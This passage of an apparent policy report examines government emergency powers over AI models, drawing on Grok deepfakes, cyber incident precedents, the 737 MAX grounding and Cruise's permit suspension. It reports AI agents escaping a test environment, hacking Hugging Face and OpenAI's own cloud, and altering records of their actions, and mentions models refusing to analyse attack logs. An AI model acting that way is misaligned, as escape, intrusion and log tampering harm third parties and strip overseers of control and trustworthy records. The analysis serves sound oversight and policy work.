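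French ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January 2026 and asked regulators to check whether X was complying with the EU's Digital Services Act. The table counts days from that date.

| Where | Action | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Government blocks Grok | 10 January | 8 |
| Malaysia | Communications regulator blocks Grok | 11 January | 9 |
| Britain | Media regulator Ofcom opens an investigation | 12 January | 10 |
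| California | Attorney general opens an investigation | 14 January | 12 |
| Philippines | Technology department blocks Grok | 16 January | 14 |
| European Union | European Commission opens an investigation | 26 January | 24 |
| Britain | Data protection regulator opens an investigation | 3 February | 32 |
| Ireland | Data Protection Commission opens an investigation | By 17 February | 46 |

The three countries that blocked Grok took about as long to do so as Ofcom and California took to open cases, and opening a case does not by itself change a product. On 11 June, more than five months after the French report, Canada's privacy commissioner announced that Grok had violated the law. Japanese officials summoned X's local subsidiary on 9 January, but the country's AI law allowed them to issue only non-binding guidance.

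X restricted Grok in stages. On 9 January it limited image replies on the network to paying subscribers, though anyone could still use a separate editing button or the Grok website. AFP's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026) reports that on 14 January X announced it would "geoblock" images of real people in bikinis or underwear in certain places. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had become the first countries to block the chatbot, according to Ng and Tarigan's *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok* (2026). The British prime minister had refused to rule out banning X, and DW reported that California's attorney general announced his investigation on 14 January, before X's statement.

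So much happened in one week that nobody can say which threat mattered most. Indonesia's and Malaysia's measures took effect immediately, but Britain and California could threaten X in larger markets. The Philippine block is easier to interpret because the government lifted it on 21 January, after xAI, Grok's developer, promised to remove particular tools.

Malaysia restored access on 23 January. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported that Indonesia had restored it by that weekend, though other reports give 1 February. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines all acted on promises from the company and said they would keep monitoring it. Reporters found on 26 January that Grok could still undress people in photographs, and *Wired* found in June that it was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women. Anyone with an X account could see the original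 harm, but confirming the fix required testing several versions of Grok with many differently worded requests.

American law offers a narrower remedy for such images. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the FTC enforces this duty, according to testimony by the FTC (2026). Victims still have to find the images first, and the duty does not include fixing the model that made them.

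State and local governments turned to broader laws. On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from producing sexual deepfakes, and in March the city of Baltimore sued the company under consumer protection law.

### When the legal ground is a proxy

Officials use a proxy ground when they rely on a law to address a danger it does not cover. The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on a proxy ground, because officials wanted a better filter but used an export licensing rule. Privacy and deception laws are tempting proxies because they apply to nearly every chatbot. All chatbots process personal data, and nearly all developers make claims about safety.

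Defenders of proxy grounds can argue that stopping a dangerous model protects people whichever law is used. They can add that waiting for a perfect statute could take years, and that a company that has broken privacy law has no right to continue just because officials are also worried about something else. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act would not itself have required the warnings that Italy's competition authority sought from DeepSeek. The authority relied on consumer law instead, and the warnings addressed the problem it had identified.

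The objection is that the legal ground for an order determines what the company has to fix. Suppose the Garante had blocked ChatGPT because it feared the model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI could have met all seven conditions for lifting the block and brought back the same model with a better privacy notice. Conversely, a developer might repair a dangerous flaw in a day but stay offline for weeks over its legal basis for training.

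The legal ground for an order also affects who gives technical advice. Privacy lawyers can judge a consent form, but they are not the right people to judge whether a jailbreak works. If a company challenges the order, the court will also focus on the privacy question, and the evidence about the real danger may never come up. Officials who can find a privacy fault in any chatbot may also use this power selectively, against a foreign company or one that has annoyed the government.

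In the Philippines, the government relied on laws against child pornography and cybercrime, so the images themselves were the violation, and it could ask xAI to remove the tools that produced them. ChatGPT was a mixed case. The leak was a real privacy problem and some of the conditions concerned children, but the conditions did little about the unsuitable answers that the Garante feared children would see.

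A proxy is therefore easier to defend for stopping a model than for deciding when it may return. An order to stop processing data takes a hosted chatbot offline whatever the danger is, and under Article 66 the order can last up to three months, which would give specialists time to test the model and its repair. But if they found that the model was still dangerous, a data protection authority could keep it offline only if a breach of data protection law continued. Otherwise, another agency would have to act under its own powers.

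## Cyber incident response as a precedent

American agencies have years of practice responding quickly when computers they do not own are hacked. Where legal power and technical skill were in different hands, they have usually divided the work in advance or had one agency give orders on another's advice. An AI emergency may also be a cyber incident, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs an online library of AI models and data.

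### Presidential Policy Directive 41

Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama issued in July 2016, splits the federal response to a cyber incident into three lines of work that run at the same time. For major incidents, it names a lead agency for each.

| Line of work | Lead agency | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI | Investigate, collect evidence, identify the attacker, find other victims |
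| Asset response | Department of Homeland Security | Help victims protect and repair their systems, warn others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Share intelligence, analyse trends, identify what the government does not know |

The directive assigns asset response to a Homeland Security centre that later became part of CISA. A private company hit by an incident deals with its own customers, lawyers and lost business.

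A fixed division saves time because nobody has to negotiate roles during the attack. Technicians can start repairs while detectives are still collecting evidence. Whichever agency hears of an incident first must quickly tell the others, so a company that calls the wrong office should still reach the right one. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, said the directive would help answer a question she often heard from companies: "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?" When Amazon told the White House about its jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, no published plan assigned an agency to test the report.

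Agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to harm national security, the economy, public confidence or public health. Any two agencies that regularly attend cyber policy meetings can request a group, and private companies can join. These groups can be slow to form. After the SolarWinds attack in 2020, the National Security Council activated one three days after CISA's emergency order, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*.

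PPD-41 expressly leaves every agency's legal powers unchanged. It also covers only threats to computers, networks and data. Officials could probably apply it to a jailbreak that produces attack code, since its definition includes weaknesses attackers could exploit. The directive would not cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm or helps someone plan a biological weapon.

### The SolarWinds directive

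In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to monitor their networks. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. On the night of Sunday 13 December, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2020) announced an emergency directive telling civilian federal agencies to disconnect or power down Orion immediately. Each department's chief information officer had to confirm compliance by noon on Monday.

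CISA's *ED 21-01* gives the legal and technical basis for the order to disconnect Orion. The law requires only a substantial threat that is "known or reasonably suspected", and CISA's director can act without asking a court. The agency gave three reasons for the order: attackers were already exploiting Orion, major federal networks used it widely, and a successful break-in would do grave damage. Disconnecting it was the only known remedy. CISA had both the legal power to give the order and staff who understood the problem.

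The order also accounted for differences in agencies' technical skill. Agencies with the right staff and tools had to copy the machines' memory for investigators before disconnecting them, while the rest disconnected them without this step. An AI order could similarly require a large developer to preserve records before a shutdown but exempt a small firm running a licensed model, which may not know how.

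The first version of the order told agencies to disconnect some software that never contained the malicious code. CISA learned this and published a shorter list of affected versions five days later. Acting first and correcting the order later protected agencies while the facts were unclear, but left them without some harmless software for a few days.

Guidance issued on 6 January 2021 set the conditions for using Orion again. Agencies had to run a specified newer version or a later one. The NSA had examined that version and found it free of the malicious code. If investigators had found signs that intruders had gone further into an agency's network, the agency also had to consult CISA before reconnecting the affected machines. CISA still warned that the hackers might know of other weaknesses in Orion. Agencies had a clearer way to resume use than Anthropic had in June 2026, because they knew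 which version to install and who had checked it.

These directives bind only civilian federal agencies and contractors that run systems for them. Military and intelligence systems are exempt. CISA could not order SolarWinds to do anything and could only advise the company's thousands of private customers. Like a procurement order, a CISA directive about a dangerous AI model would not stop anyone outside government from using it.

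### The pipeline directives

On 7 May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut its pipeline for several days and some petrol stations ran dry. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. It can issue a security directive to private operators without public consultation if the matter is urgent. The directive lapses after 90 days unless an oversight board ratifies it.

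The TSA therefore had power over private companies that CISA lacks, but very few people to use it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the TSA's pipeline security branch had the equivalent of 14 full-time staff in fiscal 2012 and 2013 and one in 2014. The branch had six from 2015 to 2018, according to later GAO testimony. *TSA's pipeline security team has five employees* (FCW, 2019) reported that a TSA official told Congress in February 2019 that the team had five full-time employees, none with cybersecurity expertise. Six of the ten operators GAO interviewed said the level of cyber expertise among TSA staff and contractors made it harder for the agency to assess their security, according to MeriTalk.

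After the attack, the TSA used its power to bring in CISA's expertise. Its first directive, in late May 2021, required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and name a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any time. A second, in July, ordered specific protective measures, and CISA advised on the threats and countermeasures.

Operators objected that the July rules prescribed steps suited to office computers. Installing an update on a machine that controls pumps and valves may mean stopping the pipeline, and a mistake could create a safety hazard. Many asked to use other methods. In July 2022 the TSA issued a revised directive that instead required outcomes, such as keeping an attack on the office network from reaching the pipeline controls. Each operator had to propose a plan for achieving them, and the TSA would approve the plan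 and inspect the operator's compliance with it.

CISA knew about hacking and the TSA knew the law, but the operators knew best what a particular fix would break. Similarly, CAISI or the NSA may be able to confirm that a jailbreak works, but probably only the model's developer can predict how a new filter will affect customers. An order could therefore require the developer to stop a technique from working and let it choose the method. This works only if the required outcome is achievable. In June, officials reportedly wanted guardrails from Anthropic that nobody could bypass, which is not achievable. The agency would also need skilled staff to judge each plan, so more flexible rules would not solve the staffing problem of an agency with five employees.

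### The FBI's warrant to clean private servers

In early 2021, hackers broke into thousands of organisations through flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which is email server software. Microsoft released patches on 2 March, but installing them did not remove the small malicious programs that the hackers had left on many servers to get back in. Weeks later, hundreds of American servers still had these programs, often without the owners' knowledge.

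On 9 April, a federal magistrate judge in Texas gave the FBI a warrant to enter such servers remotely, copy the malicious programs as evidence and delete them. The FBI had 14 days to do so and could tell the owners afterwards. The Justice Department announced on 13 April that agents had removed the programs from hundreds of computers. The agents had not installed Microsoft's patch or looked for other malicious software, because the warrant did not cover that.

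The warrant let the FBI change computers that belonged to other people. To get it, agents had to explain to a judge what they would delete and how they would find it. The judge probably could not check the code but could limit the targets, the actions and the time. Since a 2016 change to the federal rules on warrants, one judge has been able to approve remote searches across the country when hackers have damaged computers in at least five judicial districts.

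Critics of the operation worried that the government had altered private property without asking, and that a mistake could damage a server whose owner did not know the FBI was there. In the operation's favour, owners had had more than five weeks to clean their machines, and those who had not done so left a way in for other criminals. Because of that delay, though, the case is weak evidence of how a court would perform on the first evening of an emergency. Most of the repair work had happened without a warrant. On 19 April the White House ended the special coordination groups for both SolarWinds and Exchange, citing "vastly increased patching" and fewer victims (*Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology*, 2021).

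A similar warrant could help if AI agents left copies of themselves or their tools on other people's servers. It would be less useful against a hosted model with weak safeguards, because it would authorise the FBI to delete software, not require the developer to build a better filter.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with the usual safeguards switched off. AI agents running on the two models left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, according to a study by the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research.

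Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) gives the July dates from OpenAI's own report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June warning.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents; on-call staff let the test continue |
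| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak, and Hugging Face detects and stops it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Another internal alert reports unusual account activity at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
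| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Reuters reported a different date for the first contact between the two companies. Four people, including Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, told Reuters that it took place on 20 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Both dates could be right if Wolf did not count a customer's routine enquiry. Two people also told Reuters that OpenAI recognised its agents' role after reading Hugging Face's post of 16 July, which could mean OpenAI knew earlier than its own report states. OpenAI said the Reuters story contained inaccuracies but did not identify them.

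The agents remained active after the attack at Hugging Face was stopped. Axios reports that on 19 July they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI later found that agents had also used accounts on four other online services.

The government's role is harder to trace. According to the Reuters account, Hugging Face had told the FBI about the attack before OpenAI contacted it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions only "law enforcement agencies". A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. OpenAI (2026) named a security company and the two research groups as outside helpers, but no government agency. The FBI could therefore begin the investigation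 that PPD-41 assigns to it, but neither company's account shows CISA or the intelligence agencies carrying out their roles.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the incident to the government. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why this one arguably did not qualify. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A California emergency official later told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Even if it had, California normally allows 15 days for a report, which would have been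 too slow here. OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Whether anyone could have ordered OpenAI to stop

None of the agencies involved had clear power to order OpenAI to end the test or shut down the prototype. CISA could have told federal agencies to disconnect OpenAI's products, but that would not have affected an experiment inside the company. The TSA's directives cover transport and pipelines. An is-informed letter from the Commerce Department could have kept OpenAI's foreign staff away from the prototype, but not its American staff.

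The FBI had the best legal route. While the attacker was unknown, agents could have asked a judge for warrants to gather evidence of an apparent crime and traced the attack to OpenAI's servers. Once OpenAI explained that nobody had meant to attack Hugging Face, a criminal case became harder, because federal hacking law generally requires intent. The government's legal position may therefore have weakened at about the time it learned which company to contact.

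Officials did have informal influence. OpenAI was seeking government approval to release its most powerful model at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). A company in that position would probably agree if asked to pause a test. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access to it without any public order. On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order such shutdowns, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

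If OpenAI's account is right, more legal power would not have helped much between 13 and 20 July, because nobody knew that OpenAI was the company to stop. An order could have mattered more after 27 June, when OpenAI's staff saw a warning and decided to carry on. But they had no duty to report the warning to an official, so no agency could have questioned that decision.

Officials began questioning OpenAI later. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI asking for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

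### How far the comparison holds

Like cyber responders, officials dealing with a dangerous AI model start with incomplete facts, need to examine or change systems that private companies own, and may see the damage spread while they deliberate. The methods used in cyber incidents transfer well to these shared problems. Agencies can agree in advance who investigates and who tests, issue a broad order and narrow it within days, or ask a judge to limit what officials may do.

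CISA could allow agencies to use Orion again once the NSA had checked a clean version. The main difference with an AI model is that engineers cannot patch or delete its ability to hack. That ability also overlaps with the ability to find and repair software faults, which customers want. A developer can screen requests, limit users or isolate test systems better, but the model keeps the ability. Officials can only decide whether the safeguards are good enough, which is harder than checking a software version.

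For open-weight models, even safeguards may not help. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites experts who expected that within months such models would match what OpenAI's agents did. Warning potential victims, which is part of CISA's normal work, may then do more good than giving the developer an order.

Another difference is that the developer may be both the main source of evidence and the party under investigation. Colonial Pipeline was a victim and had good reason to want the FBI's help. OpenAI's own systems were also broken into, but its agents were the attackers, it held most of the records, and the findings could delay its next product. PPD-41 tells federal responders generally to defer to the affected company about notifying other companies and the public. That respects a victim's interests, but it is risky when the company's own conduct is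 in question.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning. METR called this an excellent precedent. But the invitation covered only 7 to 13 July, which left out the ignored warning in June and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI. The agents had also altered some records of their actions. An official who needed the facts within hours would have had to rely on the company's interpretation of logs that its own models might have changed. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities need investigative powers because they often will not know what information to ask for until after a serious event.

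Governments and developers could also prevent refusals like those that led Hugging Face to use a Chinese model for its investigation. Commercial models had refused to analyse its logs of more than 17,000 events because the logs contained real attack commands. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted cyber defenders only after the attack. Likely victims and official responders could get such access in advance, much as PPD-41 sets out agencies' roles before an incident.

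### What CISA can still do

CISA's legal powers are much the same as in 2020, but it has far fewer people. By May 2026, it had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, had no permanent director, and did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos when some other agencies did. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that CISA ran at 38% of its staffing capacity during a funding shutdown at its parent department.

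The agency may recover some of this capacity. Its acting director told staff in the spring that it planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles, and many of those who stayed are experienced. Some experts doubt that CISA protected critical infrastructure very effectively even before the cuts, so restoring its old staffing would not be enough.

The shortage matters most if an AI agent breaks into government systems, where CISA can give orders. *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials and security experts expect more accidental breaches of this kind, because old software, contractors and agencies' own use of AI offer ways in. After such a breach, CISA would have to write a technically sound order overnight, as it did for SolarWinds, and correct it as facts came in. It would also have to advise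 private victims whom it cannot order to act. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had already made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with at CISA.

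## Emergency orders in aviation and self-driving cars

Unlike CISA, some aviation and road regulators can order a private company's product out of public use. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger jet, after two crashes. In October 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars drove on with a pedestrian underneath. Both agencies could act without a court's permission, but they depended on the manufacturers for important facts and took longer than the law required.

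### Three days in March 2019

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. Investigators later found that MCAS, flight control software that can push the aircraft's nose down, had contributed to both crashes, but nobody knew that for certain in the days after the second crash.

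| Date and time | Regulator | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 6 p.m. in Beijing | China | Deadline for airlines to stop flying the model | Both planes were new and crashed during take-off |
| 11 March | FAA | The model may keep flying | No data yet to support a conclusion |
| 12 March, 3 p.m. in Washington | European Union | Suspends all flights | The crashes might have similar causes |
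| 12 March, 6:10 p.m. | FAA | The model may keep flying | "No basis" for grounding it |
| 13 March, 11:45 a.m. | Canada | Bans the model | The two flight paths looked alike |
| 13 March, 3 p.m. | FAA | Grounds the model | Wreckage and refined satellite data |

The Chinese and European regulators acted on very little evidence. China grounded about 60 aircraft and promised to let them fly again once it was convinced they were safe, according to CGTN's *China to suspend commercial flights of Boeing 737 Max 8 jets* (2019). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency said in its *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0051R1* (2019) that it could not rule out similar causes and was suspending flights until it knew more.

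Canada had better evidence. Its experts compared satellite tracking data from the Ethiopian flight with data from the Lion Air flight. The transport minister, Marc Garneau, called the links "not conclusive" but said the similarities exceeded "a certain threshold in our minds", according to ATW's *Canada grounds Boeing 737 MAXs, links Lion Air, Ethiopian crashes*. PaxEx.Aero (2019) reported that the FAA had received the same tracking data on 11 March.

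The FAA changed its mind about grounding the 737 MAX after an urgent call from Boeing on the morning of 13 March. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) recounts the call as Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, described it to congressional staff. Boeing compared the two flight paths on a screen and reported that a part from the wreckage showed the wing flaps had been retracted. MCAS works only when the flaps are retracted, so the software could have been involved. Bahrami then told the acting administrator that they had to ground the fleet. Boeing also recommended a grounding that day, and President Trump announced it (Reints, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*, 2019).

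### Why the FAA waited

The FAA had certified the MAX and oversaw Boeing, so it should have known the aircraft better than any foreign regulator. Some of its engineers wanted to ground the plane because the crashes looked alike, according to a 2023 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. On 12 March one of them drafted an analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline. An official noted that this implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, Shepardson reported for Reuters. The engineer did not finish the analysis and managers did not review it, because they lacked detailed flight data.

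The inspector general found that officials at FAA headquarters and in the Seattle office that oversaw Boeing chose to wait for better data before grounding the 737 Max, and that this followed the agency's normal, if outdated, process. According to AVweb, early information about how the pilots had set up the aircraft also suggested that MCAS might not be to blame. Both points complicate the common account that managers overruled engineers, which appears in Wallace's CNN article, *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*.

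Waiting two days was less reckless than it seems from the 25% figure, because the chance of a crash in that time was about 1% if the risk was spread evenly over 60 days. But another crash could have killed more than 150 people, and American airlines had only 74 of these planes, which they could have parked while the data came in.

The FAA may also have been reluctant to reverse its earlier judgement. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more over its lifetime if the plane wasn't fixed, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

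### Delegated certification

The FAA must approve a new aircraft design before the manufacturer can sell the aircraft in the United States. Because the agency has too few staff to check everything, the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's own employees to do some of the checks on its behalf. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk work and keep new and safety-critical designs for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

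The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA sometimes did not tell the agency about safety problems, because no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees reported "undue pressure". Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

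Two less political investigations reached similar conclusions about what the FAA knew. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation experts concluded that delegation is not inherently unsafe if the regulator stays closely involved. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently (quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*). The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* adds that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

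The FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) defends the agency by stating that it sets all the safety standards and makes all the key certification decisions. That may be formally true, but the agency based those decisions on what Boeing told it. The FAA official in charge of pilot training requirements recalled Boeing describing MCAS as operating "'way' outside the normal operating envelope", with no effect on pilots' procedures. In February 2019, more than three months after the first crash, a draft FAA review still found that Boeing had complied with the rules on MCAS.

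### The emergency order and the return to service

Section 46105(c) of title 49 of the US Code lets the FAA's administrator issue an order that takes effect immediately if he decides that an aviation safety emergency requires it. The statute sets no standard of proof. FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the grounding order of 13 March, cited only "some similarities" between the crashes and "the possibility of a shared cause". The European agency had relied on much the same reasoning a day earlier, so American law probably did not force the FAA to wait.

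The order applied to airlines and anyone else flying the MAX in the United States. Planes already in the air could finish their flights, and the FAA could permit flights without passengers for storage, testing or repairs. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The order had no end date, but the administrator was to lift or change it once the emergency no longer required it.

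The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, 20 months after issuing it. The agency replaced it with a directive listing the corrections each existing aircraft needed before it could fly again, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). Airlines also had to retrain their pilots. Any airline could read these conditions, whereas the Commerce Department set its conditions for Anthropic in private talks and letters in June 2026.

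This time the FAA itself checked that the design changes met its rules, HSToday reported. But it was still not fully independent of Boeing. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that the company had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. In October 2024, nine months after a panel blew off a MAX in flight, the DOT inspector general concluded in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* that those processes were not effective.

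### Cruise and the missing footage

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the suspension letter from the California DMV (2023).

Cruise met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. By the DMV's account, the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and the company did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency. Its spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that this was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The DMV asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. It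 suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the full video at the meeting. If so, the officials missed the most important part through inattention or lack of expertise. Either way, the DMV received the footage 10 days after the meeting. It then took another 11 days to act, although its rules called for immediate suspension of a permit if public safety required it.

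Several public bodies had some power over Cruise:

- The DMV issues permits for testing and deploying driverless cars and can suspend them at once.
- The California Public Utilities Commission authorises robotaxi services. It had approved Cruise's expansion in San Francisco that August, KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported.
- NHTSA can investigate defects and order a recall anywhere in the country, but before ordering one it has to find a defect and let the manufacturer respond. It does not issue permits for driverless cars. It opened an investigation into four Cruise incidents in mid-October.
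- San Francisco had asked the commission to set safety requirements before letting robotaxis expand, according to San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), but the permits came from the state.

The federal regulator therefore knew about the second movement before the DMV did, but the DMV had the power to act faster. The two agencies overcame this mismatch between knowledge and power by talking to each other.

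### How a permit shifts the burden of proof

The DMV could suspend Cruise without proving that its cars were defective. It wrote that they "may lack the ability" to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that driverless testing posed an unreasonable risk until the department could decide whether the cars were safe. It treated Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement, which had hindered its safety review, as a separate ground for suspension.

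The suspension had no set length, and Cruise then had to show that it had corrected the problems. It could request a hearing before the DMV's own director or a representative, but the suspension would continue in the meantime. The FTC, by contrast, has to persuade a judge before it can stop a practice. A company with a suspended permit loses money while the facts are unclear, so it has a strong reason to produce evidence quickly.

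The permits also let the DMV target its order. California had separate permits for cars with and without a safety driver, and the department did not suspend Cruise's permit for testing with a driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could therefore test a repair on public roads, and its competitor Waymo could keep operating. The FAA's order was similarly narrow, grounding two versions of the 737 but not older ones.

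### What carries over to AI models

The FAA's delay suggests that giving CAISI more experts would not by itself make emergency decisions faster. Experts can think of many explanations for the same facts and may want to rule them out before acting. China's regulator acted two days earlier with less information, and was right, but the same caution would sometimes ground a safe aircraft. Officials can reduce this problem by deciding in advance how much evidence justifies a temporary stop. The inspector general told the FAA to document how it decides on groundings. No such rule existed for AI models in June 2026, when the Commerce Department, unlike the FAA, acted at once.

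Officials are likely to depend on the company even more with AI. The FAA could compare Boeing's information with satellite data from another company, and the DMV learned from NHTSA about the missing footage. With a hosted model, officials may have only the developer's records. An understaffed testing agency might also rely on developers' own safety tests, as the FAA relied on Boeing's, and have no independent view in an emergency.

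The permit carries over least to AI, because most countries do not require one to release a model. Testers can learn about a model through voluntary access before release, but that access gives them no permit to suspend. Even with a permit system, a suspension would work mainly for hosted models, because nobody can recall open weights.

As the MAX case illustrates, prior approval can also make a regulator hesitate to stop a product, because doing so suggests that the approval was a mistake.

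### Whether officials can define a dangerous capability

Aircraft faults are easier to define than dangerous model capabilities. A plane should not dive because of one bad sensor reading, and the FAA has a numerical guideline for acceptable risk. But a model's ability to find software flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Engineers can correct a known fault in flight software and test the correction, whereas testers cannot try every way of phrasing a request to a chatbot. Conditions for suspending an AI permit would therefore be harder to write than for aircraft, and conditions for restoring it would be harder still.

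This is a serious objection, but the MAX's fault was much clearer in hindsight than it was to the FAA reviewers who found MCAS compliant. The DMV was also able to act under a vague standard, "unreasonable risk", partly because it could cite something more concrete, the company's failure to disclose what its car had done. An AI permit could include similarly concrete duties, such as reporting a serious jailbreak within a day, preserving records and giving testers access. If a developer broke one of these duties, officials could suspend the permit before settling how dangerous the model was. They would still need technical judgement to decide when a repair was good enough. And if the permit also had a standard as vague as the DMV's, officials could use that standard against a company they disliked.

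## Emergency powers over AI models in the European Union, Britain and China

Of the three, China's system is closest to the permit systems that let American regulators ground the 737 MAX and suspend Cruise. Companies in China must register most public chatbots before launch, and officials can suspend the chatbots afterwards. The European Union can ask a developer to withdraw a model, but the procedure was not designed for emergencies. Britain has some of the best testers in the world, but it has no law written to let anyone act on their findings.

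### The European Union's steps from alert to fine

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

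| Step | Article | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | A panel of independent scientists warns the AI Office of a concrete risk across the EU | None |
| Information | 91 | The Commission asks the developer for documents | The Commission sets one in each request |
| Evaluation | 92 | The AI Office, or experts it appoints, test the model | The Commission sets one in each request |
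| Measures | 93 | The Commission asks the developer to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
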